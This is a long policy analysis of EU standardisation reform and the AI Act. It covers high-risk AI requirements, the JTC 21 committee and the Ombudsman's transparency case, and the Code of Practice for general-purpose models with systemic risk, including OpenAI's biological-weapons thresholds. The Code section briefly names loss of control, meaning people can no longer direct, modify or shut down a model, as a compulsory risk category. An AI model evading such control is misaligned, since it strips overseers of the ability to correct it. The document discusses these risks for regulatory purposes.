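CEN and CENELEC support the aim of faster standardisation but consider that several parts of the proposal could weaken the system. They called for a stronger system rather than a fragmented one, according to Zazoom's *CEN e CENELEC intervengono sulla proposta della Commissione UE per la revisione* (2026). Before the proposal appeared, Orgalim, which represents Europe's technology industries, had argued that the number of European standardisation organisations should stay the same because adding more would make it harder for industry to contribute.

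*A European standardisation system fit for global influence* (2025), by the digital industry group DIGITALEUROPE, opposed a new agency, arguing that it would add complexity without solving the real problems. It also called for fair compensation for copyright holders if access to harmonised standards became easier.

Small firms were more divided about the plan. In EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), three organisations that represent them welcomed letting firms rely earlier on technical specifications, which the standards bodies can produce faster than full standards. But they worried that free access would use up money that now helps small firms send experts to committees, and that the proposal seemed to limit their representatives to working on requested standards. They wanted common specifications and newly designated organisations used only as a last resort. Peixoto's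 *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) reports that the same groups issued a position paper on 3 December 2026 calling for stronger representation.

CEN and CENELEC had made a similar argument about a different law, opposing wider use of technical specifications written by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, except as a last resort. They pointed to the toy regulation, which sets strict conditions for common specifications, as a possible model, according to CADE's *European standards bodies push to keep cybersecurity certification tied to EU standards*.

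The occupational safety commission KAN views the reform from the standpoint of people who work with the products. KAN's *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives* attributes the pressure for change to a policy focus on simplification and competitiveness. The European Commission lists slow standard-setting among the ten worst barriers in the single market and considers the New Legislative Framework outdated. KAN's *Another Roadmap for the Revision of the Standardization Regulation Takes Shape* covers the plan to revise that framework and the market surveillance rules in parallel, under the name European Product Act. CEN and CENELEC's *European Product Act* supports revising them together.

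If the reform only makes standards faster and cheaper to produce, workers could get standards sooner without getting safer machines. Speed does help safety somewhat, because an outdated standard can still confer a presumption of conformity when better guards are already on sale. But that benefit depends on the faster standards being as demanding as the slower ones would have been.

The length of the delay is disputed. In March 2026, members of Parliament and Commission vice-president Stéphane Séjourné held a discussion in which speakers referred to an eight-year process. CEN and CENELEC questioned that figure in their *Updated CEN CENELEC follow up to IMCO structured dialogue with EVP Séjourné* and asked for a factual account of how long each part of the process takes. The Commission's October estimate starts from six years. The two figures may cover different stages, since a count from the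 first draft request to citation includes the time the Commission spends on consultation and assessment. New drafting organisations would not shorten those stages, and CEN and CENELEC argue that some improvements depend on the Commission as well as on themselves.

Interim documents could save time more directly, but they would somewhat weaken the claim that a standard records the state of the art. A committee can finish a technical specification sooner partly because the specification requires less agreement and less experience in use. It may therefore be closer to the newest technology but provide weaker evidence of what the field has tested and accepted. If it also gives a presumption of conformity, an authority that wants to rebut the presumption will have few accident records or comparable products to draw on.

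Specifications from outside organisations raise the *Meroni* question again. CEN's consensus process is imperfect, but its national members must withdraw conflicting standards, and its committees follow participation rules set by the legislators. An outside group may have deeper expertise but a much narrower membership, perhaps only a handful of companies that make the product. The Commission would have to make up for the narrower membership through its own review, even where the law sets no level of acceptable risk.

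## The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems

In the AI Act of 2024, Parliament and the Council applied the New Approach to software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or helps doctors read scans. The Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, and general-purpose models according to their capabilities (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025). Its rules for high-risk systems closely follow product law, with essential requirements, harmonised standards, conformity assessment and a CE marking.

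The requirements for toys and machines mainly protect health and safety, but those for AI systems also protect fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. A committee on AI may therefore have to choose how much more often a program can wrongly reject women than men, whereas a committee on toys had to choose the width of a test cylinder.

### Which systems are high-risk and who checks them

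An AI system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under an EU law listed in Annex I, such as the Medical Device Regulation. It can also be high-risk because its intended use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment, access to credit and law enforcement. The provider, the firm that develops the system and puts it on the market, can treat an Annex III system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, but must document its reasoning and register the system.

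A notified body checks a program that looks for tumours on X-ray images as part of the normal assessment of a medical device, but it does not check a hiring or credit tool. According to the preamble to an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), biometric systems are the only ones in Annex III for which the Act currently provides for notified bodies. Providers of the other systems on the list assess their own systems, even if they do not follow a harmonised standard.

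On this point the Act is more lenient than the law on toys, which requires a manufacturer that departs from the cited standard to submit the toy for examination. If the provider of a hiring tool assesses its own product too generously, nobody outside the firm is likely to notice until employers are using it. A national authority can then intervene. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the Act, has that role for many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

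### The requirements in Articles 8 to 15

Under Article 8(1), high-risk systems must meet the requirements in light of their intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art on AI and AI-related technologies". The table applies the remaining articles to a program that ranks job applicants.

| Article | What the provider must do | What the legislators left open |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and repeat this throughout the system's life | How much risk may remain |
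| 10, data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and look for bias in it | How representative is sufficient, and how much bias may remain |
| 11, technical documentation | Describe the system and demonstrate compliance before selling it | Little, because an annex lists the contents |
| 12, record-keeping | Build in automatic logs | How detailed the logs must be |
| 13, transparency | Give employers instructions that let them interpret the ranking and know its limits | How well an employer must be able to understand a result |
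| 14, human oversight | Enable a recruiter to monitor the program, overrule it and stop it | How reliably the recruiter must catch errors |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an "appropriate" level of each and state the accuracy in the instructions | Which level is appropriate |

An inspector could check some of these duties from the law alone. For example, they could check whether the program keeps logs and whether the technical file contains all the listed items. These articles come close to passing the precision test of 1985.

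Articles 9, 10 and 15 do not pass this test. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand. The legislators therefore expected numbers, but they left the provider to choose thresholds that suit the system's purpose.

Article 8's benchmark, the generally acknowledged state of the art, is less useful for AI than for machinery. A committee writing a standard for machine guards can study decades of existing designs. AI developers change their methods within months, and developers have no settled practice yet for meeting some of the Act's requirements. For example, researchers have proposed many measures of bias, and a program can do well on one and badly on another.

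### Acceptable to whom, and by what measure

Under Article 9(5), the remaining risk from each hazard, and the overall remaining risk, must be "judged to be acceptable". The Medical Device Regulation uses almost the same phrase, and in both laws the legislators did not specify who judges. The provider judges first, because it has to run the risk management system. A notified body then reviews that judgement for the X-ray program, but no one else reviews it for the hiring tool before sale.

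The Act sets the order in which providers must address risks but doesn't specify what level of risk is acceptable. Providers must first eliminate or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible", then control those they cannot eliminate, and finally inform and, where appropriate, train the organisations that use the system. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably address through design or technical information.

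Read literally, "technically feasible" makes no allowance for cost. It also lacks the Medical Device Regulation's limit on risk reduction, which depends on the balance of benefits and risks. The maker of the X-ray program must satisfy both rules.

Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino criticised an earlier version of this article in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2023). The Commission's draft required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", taking the state of the art into account. They thought this requirement was unworkable, especially if read narrowly, and would produce neither a proportionate burden nor trustworthy systems. They preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which introduced reasonableness and so left room for the values and context on which judgements about acceptable risk depend. The paper drew on negligence law and medical device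 rules to explain what a reasonable judgement would involve. It also argued that such judgements need public legitimacy, which would require detailed guidance or involvement from regulators and real input from the people affected.

The final text addresses only part of this criticism. "Technically feasible" is a little more definite than "possible", but negotiators dropped Parliament's proposal that the risk be "reasonably" judged acceptable.

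A credit-scoring example shows why better engineering cannot replace the judgement. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 800 in the first group would repay it but only 600 in the second. A program that predicts perfectly approves 800 people in the first group and 600 in the second. If the lender wants the same approval rate in both groups, it could approve 700 in each, but it would then refuse 100 people in the first group who would have repaid and lend to 100 in the second who would not. Each approach treats the groups equally in one sense and unequally in another. Article 10 requires the provider to deal with bias but does not specify which kind matters more, so somebody has to choose.

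The checks that worked in older sectors are also weaker for high-risk AI systems. Insurers count injuries from guillotines, and patients can refuse a heart valve. A rejected job applicant usually cannot refuse the software, gets none of its benefits and may never learn why the application failed. A lender sees which of its borrowers default but never finds out whether the people it turned away would have repaid. Logs and monitoring after sale will therefore produce a lot of data on a system's decisions but much less on which rejections were mistakes.

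In 2026 the legislators worded such a test differently. They banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of people without their consent, including general image generators with inadequate safeguards. According to the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match state-of-the-art measures and demonstrably prevent such images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. A provider therefore cannot defend a poor result by arguing that its competitors do no better. The preamble does not quantify "sufficiently", but it treats matching current practice and achieving an adequate result as separate conditions. The rules for high-risk systems link the two more loosely.

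### The request to CEN and CENELEC

The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the Act. The Commission sent its standardisation request in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, with a deadline of 30 April 2025. In 2025 it replaced that request with a decision adapted to the Act's final text.

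The European Commission's question-and-answer page *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes* lists the ten areas the request covers. Seven correspond to the articles on risk management, data, logs, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, with the last two counted separately. The other three are cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

JTC 21 could not simply adopt existing standards. The obvious candidate for quality management was ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard on managing AI within an organisation, but the Commission rejected it for this purpose. According to the Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), ISO understands risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the Act concerns risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A bank that follows the ISO standard might therefore treat a discriminatory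 credit tool mainly as a danger to its reputation.

In February 2025 a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. The European Commission later told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that the main problems were the standards' structure and scope, how they fitted together, and how detailed their technical requirements were. The Commission was concerned about the delay and had urged CEN and CENELEC to act. It had no plans for common specifications at that stage but was considering guidance to fill the gaps.

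### The deferral of 2026

According to the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, the legislators had planned a transition period of two or three years for high-risk systems. By late 2025 the two-year period had less than a year left, and no standard was ready. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the Act as part of a wider package on digital rules. In its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the European Trade Union Confederation did not expect the package to affect JTC 21's work much.

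Parliament and the Council adopted the amendment on 8 July 2026, less than four weeks before the duties would have started.

| Systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

According to the preamble, the dates were postponed mainly because standards, common specifications and alternative guidance were late, as were the national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment, and because keeping the old dates would have raised the cost of compliance too much.

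Postponing the law because standards were late is a problem for the theory behind the New Approach, which holds that a provider can comply by working from the law alone. If AI providers could realistically do that, late standards would be an inconvenience but hardly a reason for a 16-month delay. The nickel restriction of 1994 had to wait for CEN's test methods in much the same way. The delay in setting up national authorities partly defends the theory, because the duties would have been hard to enforce in August 2026 even with perfect standards. The new dates are also fixed, so the duties will begin whether or not JTC 21 has finished.

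The postponement lets some systems remain exempt after the requirements take effect. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a hiring tool before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the requirements, provided it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Providers revise software often, so many of these exemptions may not last long, but they give providers a reason to avoid significant design changes.

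The European Union also changed how the Act fits with other product laws. It removed machinery from the list of products to which the AI requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation of 2023, to apply by 2 August 2028. For other products under Annex I, the Commission may limit particular duties under the Act where the sector's own law protects people at least as well.

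Standards will matter more for some of these products than for a hiring tool. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid assessment by a notified body if it has applied harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements. If the product contains a high-risk AI system, the manufacturer can use that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the requirements in Articles 8 to 15.

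### The first standard, and the one on risk

The first standard for the Act is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The Commission announced the citation on 19 October (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, 2026). Three months from adoption to citation is quick compared with recent practice, perhaps because officials had followed the drafting closely.

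A quality management system is the set of procedures a firm uses to make sure it follows the rules. It sets out who approves a design, who tests it and who handles complaints. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that EN 18286, the standard for these systems, applies to providers in every sector and is part of a broader suite. The consumer organisation ANEC, which helped to draft the standard, expects stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI. ANEC notes in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that the standard also addresses risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity.

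EN 18286 was written for Article 17, which concerns the provider's organisation, while Articles 8 to 15 concern the system itself. A firm that follows the standard can presume that its procedures are sound, but not that its hiring tool, for example, is accurate enough or that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, has the same limit.

prEN 18228, on risk management, is the standard that bears directly on acceptable risk. It was still a draft when EN 18286 came out. Its drafters can write acceptable risk levels into the standard, as the committee on machine controls did with failure rates, or follow ISO 14971 and leave them to each provider.

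Failure rates would be hard to specify for AI because one standard has to cover exam-marking programs, credit scores and police tools, and no single error rate could suit all three. The ISO 14971 model is easier to apply across sectors, but notified bodies review the criteria of some device makers that use it, whereas most providers under Annex III would set their own criteria and check their own work against them.

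The checklist that the Commission agreed with CEN and CENELEC for citing standards makes the choice harder. One criterion is that a standard must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. Another is that it should avoid interpreting the legal requirements. If prEN 18228 sets a threshold for acceptable risk, it interprets the word "acceptable" in Article 9. If it sets none, each provider chooses its own. The standard could instead prescribe how a provider must arrive at its criteria, for example by consulting the groups that the system affects and publishing the reasons. Providers would still choose the level of acceptable risk, but their choices would be easier to challenge.

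### Value choices in a technical committee

Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius saw this problem soon after the Commission published its proposal. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), they argued that the real rule-making would probably take place in standardisation, because providers would find it cheaper and safer to follow a standard than to interpret the essential requirements themselves. But CEN and CENELEC had little experience of fundamental rights, and the organisations that did often lacked the means to take part in committee work.

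Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt set out three ways for standards bodies to handle hard moral questions in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* (2024). The bodies could answer the questions themselves, which would raise doubts about their democratic legitimacy. They could look for an existing consensus to write down, as one major standards body had usually done. Where none exists, however, this leaves the question to developers and users while giving the public a false sense of safety. The scholars preferred standards that require minimum testing, documentation and public reporting, so that people closer to each use can decide with good information.

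The proposal fits the credit example well. A standard could require the lender's supplier to report approval rates and error rates for each group, without specifying which differences are tolerable. But the proposal depends on someone having the authority and motive to read the report. A works council might do that for a hiring tool, but it is less obvious who would for a credit score.

Fundamental rights also fit poorly with the idea of an acceptable residual risk. An engineer can add up finger injuries across 10,000 machines and accept a low total, but a court hearing a discrimination claim looks at how the employer treated the individual applicant, and a good average is not a complete defence. A provider could therefore follow a cited standard and satisfy the AI Act while an employer using its tool still breaks equality law. To that extent, the standards cannot lower the level of protection,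 although a rejected applicant would have to discover the discrimination and bring a case.

The Commission accepts that fundamental rights are a new challenge for harmonised standards. It responds that it controls the request and the final assessment, and monitors the work in between. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation. They attend meetings and explain the law but do not draft the standards. For the final assessment, the Commission plans to rely on its own experts instead of the outside consultants it often uses.

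The rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 supports this defence. Officials compared the finished international standard with the Act, found that the standard protected the wrong party, and refused to rely on it. They could make this comparison because legislators had already decided in the Act which harms count.

European Commission officials have little basis for judging how much harm is acceptable. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it has no power to interfere with a standard's technical content once the standard meets the procedural rules and matches the essential requirements. A threshold for wrongful rejections could equally be considered technical content or the main subject of Article 9. If the Commission treats it as technical content, the committee's number stands. If the Commission treats it as the subject of Article 9, officials have to pick a number without guidance from the legislators.

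### Who sits on JTC 21

The membership of JTC 21 matters because the committee may end up making such choices. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that investigates corporate lobbying, identified 143 participants. More than half came from companies or consultancies, 16% from academia and 9% from civil society.

The Commission replied in January 2025 that the full list had more than 200 names and that it had no official figures on whom they represented. It agreed that industry supplied the majority, and called this a functional feature of highly technical standards. Later that year, however, it told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts, according to a questionnaire that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness had sent out in March 2025.

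The two counts may contradict each other less than they seem to. Corporate Europe Observatory missed at least 57 people. The questionnaire presumably covered only those who chose to answer it, and people from civil society may have been keener to do so. The comparison also depends heavily on who is classed as "independent". A self-employed consultant who advises technology firms could be listed under consultancies in one count and under independents in the other.

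Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because the participants' names and employers are not public. The committee's online platform shows which national standards body appointed an expert, but not who pays the expert's salary. A code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who else took part or for whom they work. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked for the affiliations and for minutes from one working group, the Commission said it held no document on affiliations and did not receive the minutes directly. Five officials did have access to the committee's folders.

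Counting committee participants doesn't measure influence, because large firms can pay staff to attend every meeting, while a charity may send one person to a few. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that large multinationals, often from outside Europe, dominate the committees and shape rules that small firms must follow. However, Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, chairs the working group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The trade unions lead the task group on inclusiveness, and ANEC has experts in every working group.

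Public money pays for part of this. The Commission gives an average of €1.37 million a year to ANEC for standards work of all kinds, €833,000 to the environmental coalition ECOS, €366,000 to the trade unions and €1.65 million to Small Business Standards. These organisations still report that long procedures and costs limit what they can do. ECOS mostly just monitors the AI work.

The Commission is partly right about expertise, since people who have never trained a model would struggle to write a test for robustness against manipulated data. But knowing how to measure an error rate does not make someone better placed to decide how many wrongly rejected applicants are too many, and a committee chosen for its ability to measure errors will often end up deciding how many are acceptable.

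### The Ombudsman's decision

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that because the Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law, the Commission must ensure that they are drafted with the openness expected of lawmaking. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents, and to require consultants to name their clients.

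In January 2025, the Commission told the group in writing that it was "not responsible for the content" CEN and CENELEC produced, or for how they produced it. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry that September and began by asking how this fitted with *James Elliott*, in which the Court had relied on the Commission's detailed monitoring of the standards bodies.

The Commission called the quotation incomplete because it left out the Commission's mention of its power to review the result. The Commission now accepted responsibility for monitoring the work throughout, but it opposed publishing the drafts. A standard becomes part of EU law only when the Commission cites it, so the Commission argued that the ruling in *Public.Resource.Org* does not extend to drafts, minutes or agendas. It also argued that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. Anyone can comment on a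 draft during the public enquiry.

This reading of the case law is reasonable, but it doesn't help critics, because a standard's thresholds are already fixed by the time it is law and free to read. The public enquiry comes earlier, but the draft contains only the committee's decisions, without the alternatives it rejected or the interests of those who argued for them.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, was working to increase the participation of civil society, and subjects the standards to "meaningful substantive review" before approving them. She still stressed the importance of transparency in designing measures that play a key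 role in carrying out EU law, and made several suggestions. The headline of the announcement two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), led with the request for more transparency.

The finding on review is the strongest independent support the Commission has received on this point. But the evidence is limited, because by mid-October the Commission had cited only one standard for the Act, which covers a firm's procedures. A standard on risk management would test the review on the question the two sides disagree on.

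The Ombudsman has no authority over CEN and CENELEC, so she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to influence them. The Commission pays drafting grants, and its request for AI standards already obliges CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have involved small firms and civil society. The Commission must also make another request soon, because the 2026 amendment requires it to order standards that help manufacturers comply with the AI Act and their sector's own law together. It could make the disclosure of experts' affiliations a condition of that request.

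## The AI Act's rules for models with systemic risk

In its 2021 proposal, the Commission classified AI by what a provider intends a system to do, such as ranking job applicants. A large language model has no single intended purpose, and its developer cannot list all its uses in advance. According to European Parliament Research, Parliament and the Council added a chapter on general-purpose AI models during the negotiations. All providers of such models must document them and have a copyright policy. Providers of the most capable ones, which the Act calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, must also assess and mitigate large-scale dangers.

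The legislators again stated the objectives and left the technical means to others. But the standards bodies have not yet written harmonised standards for models with systemic risk, so most large providers work from a Code of Practice drafted by independent experts. Under the Code, each provider sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

### Systemic risk and the computing threshold

Article 3(65) sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, for example from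 a model to the many products other firms build on it.

The Act's definition of systemic risk covers both an engineered pandemic and slower harms to fundamental rights. The legislators set no threshold for deaths, financial losses or probability at which a harm becomes systemic.

The definition refers to the most advanced models, so the models it covers change as the technology improves. A model that can help someone make a weapon is no less dangerous after a better model appears, but its capabilities may no longer count as high-impact. Article 51 partly avoids this problem with a fixed threshold, under which a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations) to train it.

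Engineers estimate the number of operations used in training by multiplying the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the model, by the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data, and then by six. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the Act's threshold of 10²⁵. With 120 billion parameters, it takes about 1.1 × 10²⁵ and exceeds the threshold.

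The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

Like the test cylinder for toys, the threshold is an approximation, because a developer with better methods can reach the same capabilities with less computation. Unlike the cylinder, which determines whether a toy passes, the threshold only determines which providers have the extra duties.

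### Four duties and no acceptable level

Article 55 places four duties on providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the development, sale or use of the model. They must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. They must also adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

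None of these duties sets a level of acceptable risk. Article 9 requires that the remaining risk of a high-risk system be "judged to be acceptable", but Article 55 doesn't contain the word "acceptable". A provider that halves the chance of a catastrophe has mitigated the risk, whether the chance fell from one in a million to one in two million or from one in ten to one in twenty.

Article 55 therefore fails the precision test of 1985, because an assessor could not tell from the text alone whether a model complies. Its reference to standardised protocols shows explicitly that it depends on other documents. Article 56 gives some direction to drafters of codes of practice, whose measures must be proportionate to the risks and take severity and probability into account. This requires more effort against greater dangers, as German law does for reactors, but does not specify how much effort is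 enough.

### The Code first, standards later

Providers may rely on a code of practice to show compliance until a harmonised standard is published. After that, a provider that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity for the duties the standard covers.

| Way of showing compliance | Who writes it | Legal effect | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of practice | Independent experts, in a process the AI Office organises | Providers can use it to demonstrate compliance, but it gives no presumption | In use since August 2025 |
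| Harmonised standard | European standardisation organisations | Presumption of conformity once cited | Apparently not yet requested |
| Common specifications | The Commission | Presumption of conformity | Unavailable until the Commission has requested a standard |
| The provider's own method | The provider | The Commission assesses whether it is adequate | Available to any provider |

The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes harmonised standards and codes of practice as similar practical tools, but their legal effects differ. An authority that doubts a product made to a cited standard has to rebut a presumption that it complies. The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the AI Office can find that a signatory has broken the law without first showing that the Code was deficient. Signing still helps a provider, because the Commission must take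 commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

Article 40 of the AI Act requires the Commission to request standards for high-risk systems, but for general-purpose models only "as applicable" (*Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, ai-act-law.eu). Bertuzzi (2025) reported in November 2025 that the Commission was postponing standards work for these models to test the Code in practice first. The delay might leave providers without legal certainty until at least 2030, and technical change could make the standards less relevant by the time they arrive.

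The Commission does not seem to have requested a harmonised standard for the duties on models with systemic risk, and the standards bodies have not published a draft. JTC 21, the committee working on standards for the AI Act, is occupied with high-risk systems. Without a request, the Commission also cannot write common specifications. Article 41, as adopted in 2024, allows them only if the Commission has requested a standard and not received an adequate one in time. The rules for toys set a similar condition.

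The duties for models with systemic risk, unlike those for high-risk systems, took effect on schedule in August 2025, without any standard. The Code made this possible by giving providers something to work from three weeks beforehand.

### How a provider works through the Code

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) divides the provider's work into ten commitments. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models.

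The provider first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it will manage systemic risk. The framework sets out which levels of capability the provider treats as significant, the safeguards required at each level, and when the provider expects to reach the next one. The provider must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of the framework's approval. It reassesses the framework at least once a year, and sooner if an incident or a change in its models casts doubt on the framework.

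It then identifies the risks of a particular model. Four are compulsory for every provider:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

The provider must also look for others, such as risks to critical infrastructure or from the concentration of power.

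For each risk, the provider gathers background information, tests the model, works out how the harm could occur, and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate may be a number or a label such as "moderate". A designer of machine controls, by contrast, has to calculate a rate of dangerous failures per hour.

Under Commitment 4, the provider decides whether the risk is acceptable. It defines "systemic risk tiers", which are levels of danger based mainly on what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above the model's present abilities. The provider then describes how it uses the tiers to judge acceptability and explains why this ensures that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.

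The Code requires a provider to justify its risk criteria by showing that they keep risk at an acceptable level. This is partly circular, because neither the Act nor the Code defines acceptable risk except through those criteria. A careless provider could set its first tier very high and then correctly report that its model had not reached it. The AI Office could object that the tier was not "appropriate", but it would have to find its own grounds for the objection.

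AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* emphasises that the tiers require companies to decide in advance what would be unacceptable. This is an advantage because a firm that has already built an expensive model has a strong reason to find its risks tolerable. A written tier makes that harder, although the firm can still revise its framework if it records the change and the reasons.

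The provider must add a safety margin to allow for mistakes and later changes, but the Code doesn't specify how large it should be. Suppose a firm's tier begins when a model solves 15 of 20 laboratory planning tasks, and the model solves 13. If better prompting could plausibly add another two or three, the firm should treat the model as having reached the tier. The margin must also account for capabilities that improve after the test and for safeguards that users learn to get around.

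Under the Code, a provider may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, or soon won't be, it must take measures such as holding back the release, restricting access or adding safeguards, and then assess the risks again. On paper this is stricter than the Machinery Directive, which allows a machine that misses a safety objective if the state of the art permits nothing better. The Code has no such exception, but it lets the provider decide whether its model meets the objective.

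The Code is more specific about theft. The attackers a provider has to protect the model against include a group roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. Here the Code itself sets a minimum level of protection, which shows that its drafters could do so when they had a concrete opponent in mind. A model is exempt if it is less capable than a model that anyone can download.

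Before release, the provider writes a Model Report explaining why the risks are acceptable and what would make that explanation no longer hold. The report includes test results, random samples of the model's answers and any reports by outside evaluators, whom the provider must normally involve. The provider sends it to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if it sends an interim version first. The office therefore doesn't approve models before release, whereas the Kalkar reactor needed prior approval from the German authorities.

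The Code allows a shortcut for models that are no more dangerous than a "safe reference model". A model on the market before the Code was published can serve as this reference, even without a full assessment under the Code, if the provider knows enough about it and has no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Past practice helps define what is safe enough, as it does for guillotines, but accident records for guillotines cover years of use, while a model may have been on sale for only a few months.

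After release, a provider's deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. It has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious damage to health, property or the environment. It must also publish summaries of its framework and reports, but only as far as needed to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

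Commitment 8 covers responsibility for risk inside the company. The executive who monitors risk, for instance, should not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) is a legal analysis of how providers should interpret this commitment. It examines the wording, context and purpose of the measures, compares them with practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with a checklist. It explains who should make and check decisions about risk, which is easier to specify in general terms than how much risk those people may accept.

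### Biological weapons in OpenAI's framework

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, signed the Code and has its own rules on catastrophic risk, called the Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version, published three months before the Code was finished, has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons.

A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in the field, and the help counts only if it goes beyond what the tools available in 2021 could give them. A model reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make one from start to finish without human involvement once connected to the right equipment.

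The table separates the choices in this framework according to who made them.

| Choice | The law | The Code | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which harm to prevent | Serious effects on public health and security | Biological attacks and accidents, for every provider | Severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| How to measure the danger | State-of-the-art evaluations | Measurable tiers based on capabilities | Help to novices, then help to experts or full automation |
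| What to compare it with | Nothing specified | Nothing specified | Tools available in 2021 |
| How to allow for error | Nothing specified | An "appropriate" safety margin | The size of the margin |
| How much risk may remain | Nothing specified | Whatever the provider determines to be acceptable | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Who decides on release | The provider, by implication | The provider, with defined responsibilities | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group |

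OpenAI applied the framework in July 2025 to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and carry out tasks. The company had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as "High", a safety margin of the kind the Code requires. OpenAI then added safeguards, judged them sufficient and released the product.

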